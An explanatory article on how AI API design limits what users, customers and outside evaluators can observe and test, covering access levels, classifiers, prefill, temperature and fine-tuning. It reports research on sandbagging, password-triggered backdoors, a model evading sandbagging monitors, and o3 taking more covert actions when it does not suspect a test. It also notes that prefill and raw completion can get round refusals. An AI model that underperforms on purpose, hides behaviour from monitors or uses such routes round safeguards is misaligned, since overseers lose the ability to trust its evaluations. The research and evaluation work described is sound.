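# How the Design of AI Interfaces Limits What Users and Overseers Can Observe or Do

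## What an AI interface is and who sees what through it

An AI interface is the set of inputs a company accepts for its model and the outputs it returns. Most people who use a large language model have no copy of it, because the company keeps the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, on its own servers. They send text and get text back through a chat page, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. The interface therefore determines what outsiders can ask of the model, what they can learn from its answers and what record remains afterwards.

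The provider is the company that runs the model and decides what its interface allows. The customer is the person or firm that calls the model through an account, often to build a product for others. The user is the person whose request the model answers, who may also be the customer. An overseer is anyone who checks the model or its use, such as the provider's safety staff, the customer, an outside researcher or a regulator.

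### The layers of a request

The same model weights can be offered through very different interfaces. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the two as configurations "sharing identical model weights". Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them. A vetted biologist using Mythos 5.1 and a student using Fable 5.1 can therefore ask the same question and get different answers. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 to measure what the weights can do and Fable 5.1 to measure what the public can get from them, so readers have to check which version each result describes.

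The difference lies in the layers around the model. A request to a commercial model typically passes through eight, though not every product has all of them:

1. Account check: the provider identifies the customer and looks up what that account may use.
2. System prompt: the customer, the provider or both place standing instructions ahead of the user's words.
3. Input classifier: a separate, usually smaller model screens the request and can block or redirect it.
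4. Model: the weights turn the text so far into a prediction of what comes next, one piece of text (a token) at a time.
5. Reasoning: many models write a reasoning trace, working text that precedes the answer, and the provider decides whether anyone outside sees it.
6. Tools: the model asks for a web search, a program run or a message to be sent, and the result goes back to the model, which may then ask for another.
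7. Output classifier: a second screen checks the answer before or while it goes out.
8. Log: the provider records some or all of this, and its staff or software may search the record later for misuse.

Any of these layers can change the answer. At the account check, for example, OpenAI sorts customers by risk. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model behaves more cautiously for accounts the company assesses as higher risk, and refuses them a broader range of cybersecurity help. The classifiers can also change which model replies. When Anthropic launched the earlier Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer any request that the classifiers linked to cybersecurity, to biology and chemistry, or to distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Anthropic put the share of affected sessions below 5%. It tells users when this happens;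 without the notice, they would have no simple way to know that a different model had answered.

An outsider who gets a refusal often cannot tell whether it came from the model or from a filter around it. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that someone who can only send requests and read answers cannot study the input and output filters separately from the rest of the system. The provider can. For example, OpenAI measured how safely GPT-6 Astra handles difficult requests with the system-level safeguards switched off, which isolates the effect of the model's own training. A researcher who repeats those requests through an ordinary account is testing the model and safeguards together, so the scores may differ from OpenAI's.

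### Five types of interface, one task

Suppose a user at a law firm wants a long contract summarised and the summary emailed to a colleague. Every interface below can help with this harmless request, but different parties do the work in each.

The simplest interface is a text endpoint. An endpoint is one address of an API, with its own permitted inputs and outputs, and text endpoints come in two forms. A raw completion endpoint continues any text it is given, with no fixed roles or turns, so the firm's software would send the contract followed by the word "Summary" and a colon for the model to continue. A chat endpoint separates the speakers. The firm's instructions go in the system prompt, the contract goes in the user's message, and the model writes the reply. In both cases the model only returns text, so the firm's own software has to send the email. OpenAI started with raw completion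 but later announced that it was labeling that endpoint "legacy" and planned to concentrate on chat. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed shutdown dates in September and October 2026 for the remaining completion models.

A fine-tuning endpoint trains a private copy of the model on the customer's data and serves that copy without releasing the weights. The firm might upload several hundred old contracts, each with a summary that a partner had approved. The copy would then write in the house style, but it would still return only text. Providers can stop offering this service. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new training jobs from its remaining active customers after 6 January 2027.

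With a batch endpoint, the customer submits many requests at once and collects the answers later, usually at a discount. The firm could send its whole archive in the evening and have its software email the summaries the next morning. Nobody reads the summaries as they are generated, so a strange one may go unnoticed until the job has finished.

A hosted agent is a model that uses tools over repeated steps, with the provider running both the loop and the machine it runs on. For example, a user might ask once for a file to be summarized and emailed, and the model opens the file, writes the summary, calls an email tool and checks that the message went out. Anthropic sells such a service as Claude Managed Agents. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) contrasts it with the company's first API of 2023, where each request returned one turn from the model and the customer's application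 determined the next step. With the hosted service, Anthropic's machines determine the next step, and a session log records every model call, tool call and result.

The last type, the tool-restricted sandbox, is a closed computing environment where an agent can use only listed tools, files and network addresses. If the list includes the contract folder but no email tool, the agent can save the summary to a file, but a person has to send it. If the list allows email only to the colleague's address, the agent can send the summary to nobody else. Hosted agents and sandboxes are easy to confuse because they are often provided together. "Hosted" describes who runs the agent's loop, while the sandbox limits what the loop can reach. According to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, customers can run the sandbox on Anthropic's cloud or on their own machines, and can limit the agent's web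 access to approved domains.

### Observing and doing

An interface limits what a party can observe and, separately, what that party can do. The law firm's case shows that these limits vary independently, although people often treat them as a single scale of access. The firm can change the model's weights through the fine-tuning endpoint without seeing them. A text endpoint that returns log-probabilities (the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token) lets the firm see more of how the model arrived at its summary, but doesn't let it alter the model. A user of the hosted agent can cause it to email a client and see only a line reporting that the job is finished. The firm's compliance officer can reconstruct every step from the session log a week later, when it is too late to stop any of them.

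*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) uses this distinction between observing and acting to classify the access researchers might want. Its categories are sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and getting background information such as training data. Looking at the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing an input, counts as inspecting. Overwriting those values mid-computation counts as modifying and needs a separate permission. The distinction helps in judging a provider's promises, since removing an agent's email tool makes the agent safer without giving an overseer any new information, and opening the logs to the overseer doesn't by itself prevent the agent from doing anything.

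Discussions of oversight more often use four broader terms, which Casper and colleagues define as follows. Black-box access lets someone design inputs, send them to the model and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as token probabilities or some activations. White-box access gives full access to the model's weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change to each weight would alter a result), as well as the ability to fine-tune it. Outside-the-box access covers material about the model, such as source code, training data, documentation and the provider's internal test results. Outside-the-box access alone does not let someone run their own tests on the model.

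Authors draw the boundaries between these categories differently. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) classes fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box and reserves white-box for fine-tuning with a training objective the evaluator designed. Its black-box category includes an evaluator who works before release with the classifiers off, the reasoning trace visible and a version of the model that was never trained to refuse. By the plain definition, a member of the public typing into a chat window also has black-box access. Readers told only that outsiders tested a model "with black-box access" therefore still don't know most of what those testers could see or do.

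Providers have a reason to limit deeper access to their systems. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes a spectrum of access in which, resources aside, the more access an auditor has, the closer they are to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. It also treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs, because it yields evidence about the actual system. Deeper access does reveal faults that black-box testing misses.

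Without any special arrangement, the parties to a commercial API see roughly this:

| Party | Sees by default | Does not see by default |
|---|---|---|
| User | Own request and the final answer; sometimes a notice that another model answered | The customer's system prompt, classifier results, the log |
| Customer | Its system prompt, its product's requests and answers, calls to its own tools; with a hosted agent, the session history | Weights, the workings of the classifiers, any reasoning the provider withholds |
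| Provider | Requests, answers, reasoning, classifier results and account details, for as long as it keeps them | What people do with an answer; most of what happens on the customer's own machines |
| Outside researcher | What any customer sees of their own requests, plus published documents | Other people's traffic, model internals, unpublished tests |
| Regulator | Published documents and whatever the law obliges the provider to hand over | Logs and internals, unless it has and uses a power to demand them |

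Only the provider can see the whole path of a request. Under a zero data retention contract, however, the provider does not store a customer's requests and answers after serving them.

### Structured access and its bargain

This arrangement goes back to June 2020, when OpenAI (2020) offered its GPT-3 models through a "text in, text out" API instead of publishing the weights. OpenAI said that sales would pay for research, that few firms could afford to run such large models themselves, and that it could respond to misuse, which it could not do once people had their own copies. It admitted only approved customers, reviewed each product before it went live and said it would cut off harmful ones. Tens of thousands of researchers applied to its academic programme, and OpenAI began with a very small number of them.

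*Structured Access* (Toby Shevlane, 2022) turned the practice of letting people use a model without having a copy into a general proposal. Shevlane describes a model as both information, in the form of a file that anyone can copy, and a tool. He argues that withholding part of the information is a poor safeguard, citing DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. Microsoft researchers therefore published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either could not run it or found substitute code online and gained full access. Providing access only to the tool allows much more selective control. The provider can set rules on use, monitor whether people follow them and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. Shevlane adds that the provider must also stop users from modifying or copying the model, since otherwise they could remove the rules.

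In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane argues that researchers can study a model through the interface while its spread is still reversible. He also argues that providers should give researchers more access than customers get, for example by running a researcher's analysis code on the weights and sending back the results. This is meant to let outsiders check the model while the provider keeps control of it.

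The obvious worry is that the provider decides both what to restrict and how closely anyone may examine the restrictions. Shevlane suggested that governments could regulate access decisions and require a minimum of access for researchers, or that a neutral body could make the decisions instead. He also doubted that publishing weights spreads power as widely as people assume, since it lets each person use a model but gives them no say over how others use it. That is a fair point about open release, but it does not address the provider's control over outside scrutiny. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators still often had only black-box access, limited and often unverifiable information, and days rather than weeks to work. Providers' control over their models has held up far better than outsiders' ability to examine it.

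Releasing the weights reverses most of this. Anyone who downloads them can inspect every parameter and activation, fine-tune the model, remove its safeguards and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version. No provider can withdraw the model, check users' accounts or log its use, so the developer cannot see what people do with it. However, a company that hosts the downloaded model for others becomes the provider and can keep its own log. The model is fully observable, but the developer can still withhold the training data and internal test results.

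## Deciding what access a question needs

How much access overseers need depends on the claim they are testing. An ordinary account is enough to check whether a shop's chatbot refuses to discuss rival products, but it is usually not enough to find out whether the chatbot's underlying model is more capable than its test scores suggest.

A short procedure matches the access to the claim:

1. State the claim precisely enough that it could turn out false, including which version of the model it covers and which safeguards are on.
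2. Describe an observation that would refute it.
3. Name the least access that would reveal that observation if it existed.

For three common claims, it gives these answers:

| Claim | What would refute it | Least access for a meaningful test |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses request X | One answer that complies | Queries to the version the claim covers; log-probabilities if compliance is rare |
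| The model cannot do Y | One success at Y, however the tester obtains it | A version without safeguards, and permission to fine-tune it |
| The model has no hidden behaviour Z | An input that sets off Z, or signs of Z inside the model | Activations, gradients and fine-tuning, preferably with the training data |

A lucky tester could refute any of these claims with a single ordinary query. Access matters most when the tester finds nothing, because a clean result is evidence only if the method could have found the problem.

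### "The model refuses request X"

An ordinary account with every filter running is the right way to test a provider's claim that its product refuses a request. Testing a claim about the model itself requires switching off the filtering classifiers.

A tester has to ask more than once because a model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose the model has probability p of complying with a request on each try. The chance of seeing at least one compliant answer in n tries is 1-(1-p)^n. Reaching a 95% chance takes n = ln(0.05)/ln(1-p) tries, or about 3/p when p is small. A behaviour that appears once in 100 answers takes about 300 tries, and one that appears once in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

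A tester who sees n refusals in a row can use the same formula to rule out, with 95% confidence, only compliance rates above about 3/n. After 100 refusals out of 100, that limit is about 3%, so a service that received a million such requests a day could still produce as many as 30,000 compliant answers daily.

With log-probabilities, a tester can measure the chance of a rare response in far fewer calls than by sampling. For example, a tester might submit the first four tokens of a compliant answer to an interface that returns the model's log-probability for each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the values are -3.0, -2.5, -2.0 and -1.5, they add up to -9, so the model would write this opening with probability e^-9, or about 0.00012. The tester gets this result in one call, whereas sampling would take about 24,000 tries to have a 95% chance of producing the opening even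 once.

That figure covers one exact string after one prompt. The model might comply in many other words, so the true compliance rate could be far higher. A thousand different openings, each as likely as this one, would add up to about 12%. The rate could also be lower, because a model can open helpfully and then refuse. If the model reasons before it answers, the score holds only for the reasoning trace that came before it. Scoring therefore works best for a rare answer that the tester can write down in advance. If the behaviour could be worded in many ways but the tester would recognise it in any of them, sampling is a better fit. Providers also have a reason to withhold scores, because outsiders can use them to work out some of a model's internal dimensions.

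Neither method can establish the broader claim that the model refuses X however a user phrases the request. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. A tester can try only a tiny fraction of them, so the model may be capable of worse answers than any the tester finds.

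### What queries alone can miss

Casper and colleagues start from that limit to argue that audits need more than black-box access. Testers can try only a few of the possible inputs, so their results depend on their guesses about where problems lie. Black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding failures outside the usual test sets, such as backdoors, which are behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. A developer who knows the test questions can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Testing through a provider's API makes this easier because, as *Double Blind Evals* (2026) notes, the provider receives the questions in plain text.

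Deeper access lets testers use more methods. For example, a tester with access to gradients can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, while a tester who can only query the model has to use trial and error. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box access", in which the tester can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights. They say this allows every attack, interpretability method and fine-tuning test that full white-box access does. An overseer who needs to examine a model's internals therefore rarely needs a copy of it.

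In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways, such as input/output auditing, to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated, but queries do work best for some questions. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers and had a simulated auditor estimate how differently each one treated two groups. When the analysis model was large enough, extra queries reduced the auditor's average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifiers' internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap between two groups is a difference between average outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from outputs alone.

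The result reversed when the auditor had to detect whether a developer had swapped the model's real response for its response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the final predictions did no better than chance, however many queries they made. They improved as they saw more of the internals, which are harder to fake convincingly than a single answer. Google's argument therefore holds for claims about average outputs when the provider reports them truthfully, but it is much weaker when the provider's truthfulness is in doubt.

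### "The model cannot do Y"

A model can fail a test because it lacks the skill, it refuses, the tester asked badly, or it is sandbagging, which means scoring below its real ability. Testers often cannot tell which from ordinary queries. Testing a version without refusal training or classifiers rules out refusal, and fine-tuning helps them tell the other causes apart.

Che and colleagues measured how much testers can miss when they only prompt a model. They used eight "unlearning" methods to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, to lose biological knowledge that someone could misuse. They saved eight versions from each method and added one published model, for a total of 65. Then they tried to bring the knowledge back with 11 attacks. Five changed only the prompt, and six tampered with the model by altering its activations, removing some of its weights or fine-tuning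 it.

The original model answered 70% of the multiple-choice biology questions correctly. The method that best removed the knowledge while preserving general ability cut this to 26%, close to guessing. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, so a tester limited to prompts would probably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised the score to 66%.

The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, supplied a private prompt attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. One unlearning method resisted most of these attacks, but its models struggled to write fluent text. The team also tested nine refusal-tuned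 and uncensored models on harmful requests, and fine-tuning again tended to beat prompting.

All these models derive from one small Llama model, so the figures may not carry over to the largest systems. Users can tamper with a model themselves if the provider publishes its weights or offers a fine-tuning endpoint. If they can only send prompts, tampering gives a cautious estimate of what a future prompt might extract, and it may overstate the danger. *TamperBench* (2026) has since collected attacks and defences of this kind into a common toolkit, which should make results easier to compare.

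In those experiments, the researchers had suppressed the knowledge themselves and knew it might still be there. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, in which the investigators did not know which models were underperforming. A red team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which scored below their ability unless the input contained a hidden password. The other three were harmless, though two of them had odd habits meant to look suspicious. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations. It classified one of the five models correctly and declared only Cedar, a sandbagger, fit for release.

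In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It caught Cedar and cleared one harmless model, but wrongly reversed its verdict on the other sandbagger, ending with two of five correct. Later analysis showed that training on a single correct answer from the same test restored both sandbaggers to full performance. The blue team had run out of time to try this on the task where the second one underperformed. Training on other tasks did not work, and training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

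To test the claim that a model "cannot do Y", an overseer can fine-tune it on a few correct answers and measure it again, without settling why the first score was low. This requires an interface that accepts the overseer's own training data and at least one correct answer, which may be hard to obtain for a task that no expert has yet solved. The experiment covered only ten models, including five from a trial round, and one blue team. Fine-tuning might work less well on models that learned to underperform in some other way.

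Reading a model's internals has been less dependable than training it. Activation detectors gave the blue team some correct warnings, but the harmless models' odd habits also set them off, so the team did not trust them. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* that one such detector flagged 99% of the examples from harmless fine-tuned models, so it was detecting fine-tuning rather than sandbagging. Another test adds random noise to the weights, which can disrupt sandbagging while leaving much of the model's skill intact. This test requires access to the weights (*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, 2026).

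The problem extends beyond small research models. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when prompted to underperform on tests, could evade even monitors built to detect sandbagging. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a reason to give evaluators deeper access. The finding does not show that the model underperforms without being told to.

### "The model has no hidden behaviour Z"

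Sampling is weakest for finding hidden behaviours, because they may never appear in response to ordinary prompts. Suppose a prompt triggers a backdoor only if it contains a particular string of eight lowercase letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, so by the 3/p rule a tester guessing at random would need more than 600 billion prompts for a 95% chance of finding the backdoor. A tester who didn't know that the trigger was a string of letters would have even more possibilities to search.

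*AI Integrity* (2026), a study of backdoors and secret loyalties in AI models, says that white-box methods can often detect backdoors that black-box tests miss. It also says that both kinds of test face serious difficulties, and recommends combining white-box tests with an audit of the training data. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. Because the first team had both the weights and the training data, the game does not show which made the difference.

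Goyal and colleagues' work on lies shows how much access to internals helps. They trained small detectors on transcripts from four open-weight language models, some of which had followed an instruction to deceive, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 transcripts but no activations, the detectors averaged 0.90. With only 100 transcripts and one layer's activations, they averaged 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and that layer they reached 0.98. But when the team tested the best-equipped detectors on kinds of lie absent from their training, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, it was close to chance on two of the models. An overseer looking for an unknown behaviour also has no examples of it to train on, so even full access to activations leaves a good chance of missing it.

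A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI to study this in OpenAI's o3 model. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 speculated about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment required the ability to edit the model's reasoning trace. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) also reports Anthropic's internal analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found signs of test awareness in the reasoning trace at a rate of 0.8% and in the activations at a rate of 6.5%. An outside tester who could read only the trace would have missed most of these signs. Apollo has a commercial interest in deeper access, but the Mythos figures come from Anthropic.

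No level of access lets an overseer prove that a model has no hidden behaviour. An overseer can support a narrower claim, for example that a set of methods found planted backdoors in eight out of ten test copies and found nothing in the original. This test requires permission to fine-tune copies as well as examine them, because someone has to plant the backdoors. The result still provides little evidence about behaviours unlike the planted ones.

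### The access levels AL1 to AL3

Evaluators and providers also need a common way to describe what they have agreed on. In their January 2026 taxonomy, Charnock and colleagues separate access to the model, information about it and time to work. They combine these into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the one before. They believe these levels match the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

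| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release; versions from earlier in training; a version without refusal training; the raw reasoning trace; classifiers on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; sampling controls; log-probabilities; classifier responses | Full activations and gradients; fine-tuning with the evaluator's own objective; full access to the classifiers |
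| Information | System prompt and tools; topics included in and excluded from training; statements about internal tests; design and performance of the filters | Tool and data configurations; sampling settings; detailed test methods | Contents of the datasets; full internal test reports; design of the agent software; filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
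| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes, where the release decision depends on the results |

Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues note that a short deadline makes extra documents less useful because evaluators don't have time to read them. Log-probabilities can save some time because they give reliable estimates from fewer samples. Other limits on access are harder to overcome. For example, evaluators who can only send queries may find a backdoor almost impossible to detect, even with a full description of the training data.

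The levels make access easier to describe, but an overseer can ask for only the parts of a level that a question needs. Checking a rare answer to request X requires AL2's log-probabilities but not its fine-tuning. Testing whether the model can do Y requires the fine-tuning, and searching for a hidden behaviour requires most of AL3. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 feasible for the leading companies today, but they worked from public information and may have missed confidential arrangements.

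They also wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models. Publications up to November 2026 report no such pilot, although access has improved in other ways. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluation organisation, non-public information and access to internal models with their raw reasoning. Under the January taxonomy, this still counts as black-box model access. In May, Apollo Research was still asking for access to activations. In September, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* described most outside evaluations as tests through an API. In November, *Double Blind Evals* reported no known case of an outside evaluator receiving unencrypted frontier weights to keep a benchmark secret, but a provider can allow white-box tests without handing over the weights.

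### Objections to deeper access

Providers worry most about leaks. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and examine its classifiers learns which safeguards fail, and that knowledge would help an attacker. Evaluators who work for several companies might also carry trade secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues reply in the January paper that evaluators can run many grey-box and white-box tests through an API while the weights stay on the provider's servers. They also propose accounts that expire automatically, records of every file opened, and confidentiality agreements. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, recommends that security concerns should not delay safety-critical evaluation.

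Someone who stole an evaluator's login could also try to copy the weights, switch off safety controls or insert a backdoor. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that evaluators work in the provider's offices, under supervision and on company-managed devices. This reduces the risk from stolen logins, but evaluators on site may overhear things unrelated to their work. Proposed remedies include separate rooms and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor, similar to the one-year limit on some US bank examiners. Running experiments on a separate copy of the model would also keep an evaluator's changes out of the version customers use.

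The replies about staff time are less convincing. Charnock and colleagues suggest in both papers that providers appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation, and the September paper adds standard contracts. These would reduce the paperwork, but the investigation itself can still grow. When METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, examined an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, two planned days on site became six, and the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000 in API credits. Few organisations can do this work, so a longer investigation leaves less time for others. Goyal and colleagues suggest bargaining, in which a provider that refuses access to internals offers more queries or computing power instead. Their results show that this is a reasonable trade for measuring a gap between groups, but in the lie-detection test 3,000 transcripts without activations were still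 slightly less useful than 100 with them.

Providers may also fear what an evaluator will find and publish. The September paper says they will largely have to accept this risk, because the purpose of an assessment is to find problems. It suggests letting providers correct factual errors, redact sensitive details and publish a response. It also mentions exit clauses that would let a provider withdraw before the findings are published. These would undermine the assessment, since a provider could agree to every test and then block unfavourable results. Readers of a favourable report therefore need to know whether the evaluator was free to publish unfavourable findings.

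## Choosing which controls and scores a text endpoint exposes

Most overseers cannot negotiate special access and use the same text endpoint as any paying customer, so what they can measure depends on the settings the provider leaves open to everyone. Providers now leave fewer settings open. In 2020, a customer of OpenAI's API could send text in any form, choose how randomly the model picked its words, and read the probability of each one. Customers can do very little of this with the strongest models of late 2026.

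Providers may remove a setting because it helps people get harmful answers or copy the model, or because it works badly with models that reason before they answer. Researchers can then no longer use that setting to measure the model.

According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, the Fable 5.1 API returns an error if a customer tries to prefill the answer (write its opening words), force the model to call a tool, or switch reasoning off. Fable 5 already rejected prefills and requests to switch reasoning off, but it accepted forced tool calls. All three restrictions remain in Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*.

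The table compares recent models from the three companies, based on their own documentation except where it mentions users' reports.

| Control | OpenAI GPT-6 family | Anthropic Claude | Google Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | No option listed | Error on Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2; restricted on Opus 5 | Google tells customers to remove it |
| Temperature and similar settings | Only with reasoning off | Restricted on Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5 | Google tells customers to remove them |
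| Forced tool calls | Not among the settings to remove | Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 accept them; Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 do not | Not among the settings to remove |
| Reasoning off | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra allow it; GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not | Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 allow it; Opus 5.5 and the Fable models do not | Not available |
| Log-probabilities | Only with reasoning off | No option listed | No option listed; users report errors on earlier Gemini models |

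### Raw completion and chat

Raw completion and chat endpoints run the same kind of computation. For a chat endpoint, the provider's software joins the system prompt, the earlier messages and the new request into one text. It adds markers that show who is speaking, and the model continues after the marker that opens its own turn. With raw completion, the customer writes all the text that the model continues.

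This freedom is useful for research. For example, a researcher can enter the first half of a news article and check whether the model reproduces the rest word for word, which would suggest that the article was in its training data. Raw completion also suits base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further to follow instructions or refuse requests. Researchers can compare a base model with the chat model built from it to see what the later training changed. Not every model that takes raw text is a base model, however. OpenAI's davinci-002 was one, but gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained to follow instructions.

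The same freedom makes misuse easier. Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests that arrive in a user's turn, but this training may not carry over to text that looks like a half-finished document. Base models have no refusal training. Filtering is also harder, because nothing in the text separates the customer's instructions from the material they apply to.

OpenAI set 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, davinci-002 and a smaller base model, babbage-002, and 23 October for the completion versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. By November, OpenAI no longer listed any completion model among its upcoming shutdowns. It had recommended only newer chat models as replacements, which can do most commercial work but can't replace a base model in an experiment.

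OpenAI also scheduled its Evals platform, where customers built and ran tests of its models, to close on 30 November 2026. Existing tests had become read-only a month earlier. This is a smaller loss for overseers, because they can run the same tests through the ordinary API with their own software. OpenAI directs customers to Promptfoo, a separate testing tool. One advantage of moving the tests elsewhere is that the provider no longer hosts the scoring rules and results, although it still receives the questions.

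### Prefill

Prefill gives chat customers some of the control that raw completion offered. The customer writes the first words of the model's answer, and the model continues from there. A researcher might open an answer with a factual error and count how often the model corrects it. Another might open with "The correct option is", so the next token shows the model's choice. Prefill can also place a model in a situation it would rarely reach by itself, such as halfway through a bad plan.

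Letting users write the start of a model's answer also allows misuse. The first few words often determine whether the model helps or refuses, so a user who writes a compliant opening may avoid a refusal. An output classifier reduces this risk because it screens the finished answer regardless of who wrote the opening.

Anthropic tells customers to use system prompt instructions instead of prefill. These can replace prefill for getting a certain format, but they are a poor substitute in experiments on how a model recovers from a bad start. The researcher has to ask the model to make an error, and it may then behave differently from a model whose answer already contains one. Researchers can still write earlier assistant messages into a conversation, as customers do when they supply worked examples, but the model then begins a new turn and gets another chance to refuse.

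### Temperature and other sampling settings

Temperature controls how strongly the model favours its most likely tokens. If z_i is the model's score for token i, the model picks that token with probability

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T),

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all tokens. At T = 1 the model uses its own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest tokens, and higher ones give unlikely tokens a better chance. Two related settings, top-k and top-p, discard unlikely tokens altogether. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p.

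Temperature can greatly change a measured refusal rate. Suppose a model's first token decides whether it refuses or complies, and at T = 1 it complies 1% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 99. Halving the temperature squares those odds, giving 1 to 9,801, and doubling it takes their square root, giving about 1 to 10. A tester would therefore need roughly 300 tries to catch the model complying at T = 1, about 30 at T = 2, and nearly 30,000 at T = 0.5.

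Raising the temperature lets a researcher find rare answers with fewer requests, and lowering it makes repeated runs more alike. Someone looking for a harmful answer can also raise it, although a high temperature makes long answers less coherent. People who want to distil a model may raise it to collect more varied text. Controlling the temperature gives misusers little that they couldn't get by sending the same request many times.

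Providers have restricted these settings in stages. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic let customers set temperature or top-p but not both. A user in the forum thread *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?* reported that Opus 4.7 rejected any value other than the default. Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k on 21 July 2026. For Gemini 4, it tells customers to remove them, along with penalties for repeated words and requests for more than one answer at a time, so a tester who needs 300 answers now has to send 300 requests.

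Google says its models manage their own sampling "for optimal results" and advises customers who want consistent answers to write explicit rules in the system instruction. Those rules may make answers more alike, but they don't show a researcher how much randomness remains. If the provider doesn't disclose its sampling settings, a tester who sees one compliant answer in 10,000 can't tell whether compliance is rare because of the model itself or because the temperature is low. This doesn't affect a claim about the product until the provider changes the settings, after which the old result may no longer hold.

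### Forced tool calls

Many APIs let the customer require the model to call a tool, or one particular tool, instead of replying in text. Researchers can use this to get uniform data by defining a tool that records a verdict and a confidence score, then forcing the model to call it for every case. Forcing a call also takes away the model's option to decline in words, which is riskier when the tool sends a message or changes a file than when it records a verdict.

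*What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* says Anthropic ended forced tool calls because they would make the model skip its reasoning step, reason inside the tool's input fields instead, and fill those fields in less well. Anthropic recommends telling the model when to use the tool and turning on a strict mode that makes any call fit the required format.

Researchers probably lose the least by giving up this control. Strict mode still keeps the format uniform, and letting the model decline provides evidence about its willingness as well as its answer. The drawback is missing data. If the model declines 80 of the 1,000 cases, those 80 are unlikely to be a random sample, so the researcher has to report them separately instead of just averaging the other 920.

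### Switching reasoning off

Running the same test with reasoning on and off shows how much a model can do without writing out its steps. This matters for oversight because someone who reads a reasoning trace can catch only what the model writes there. If a model solves a task just as well with reasoning off, it can do the work without showing it in the trace.

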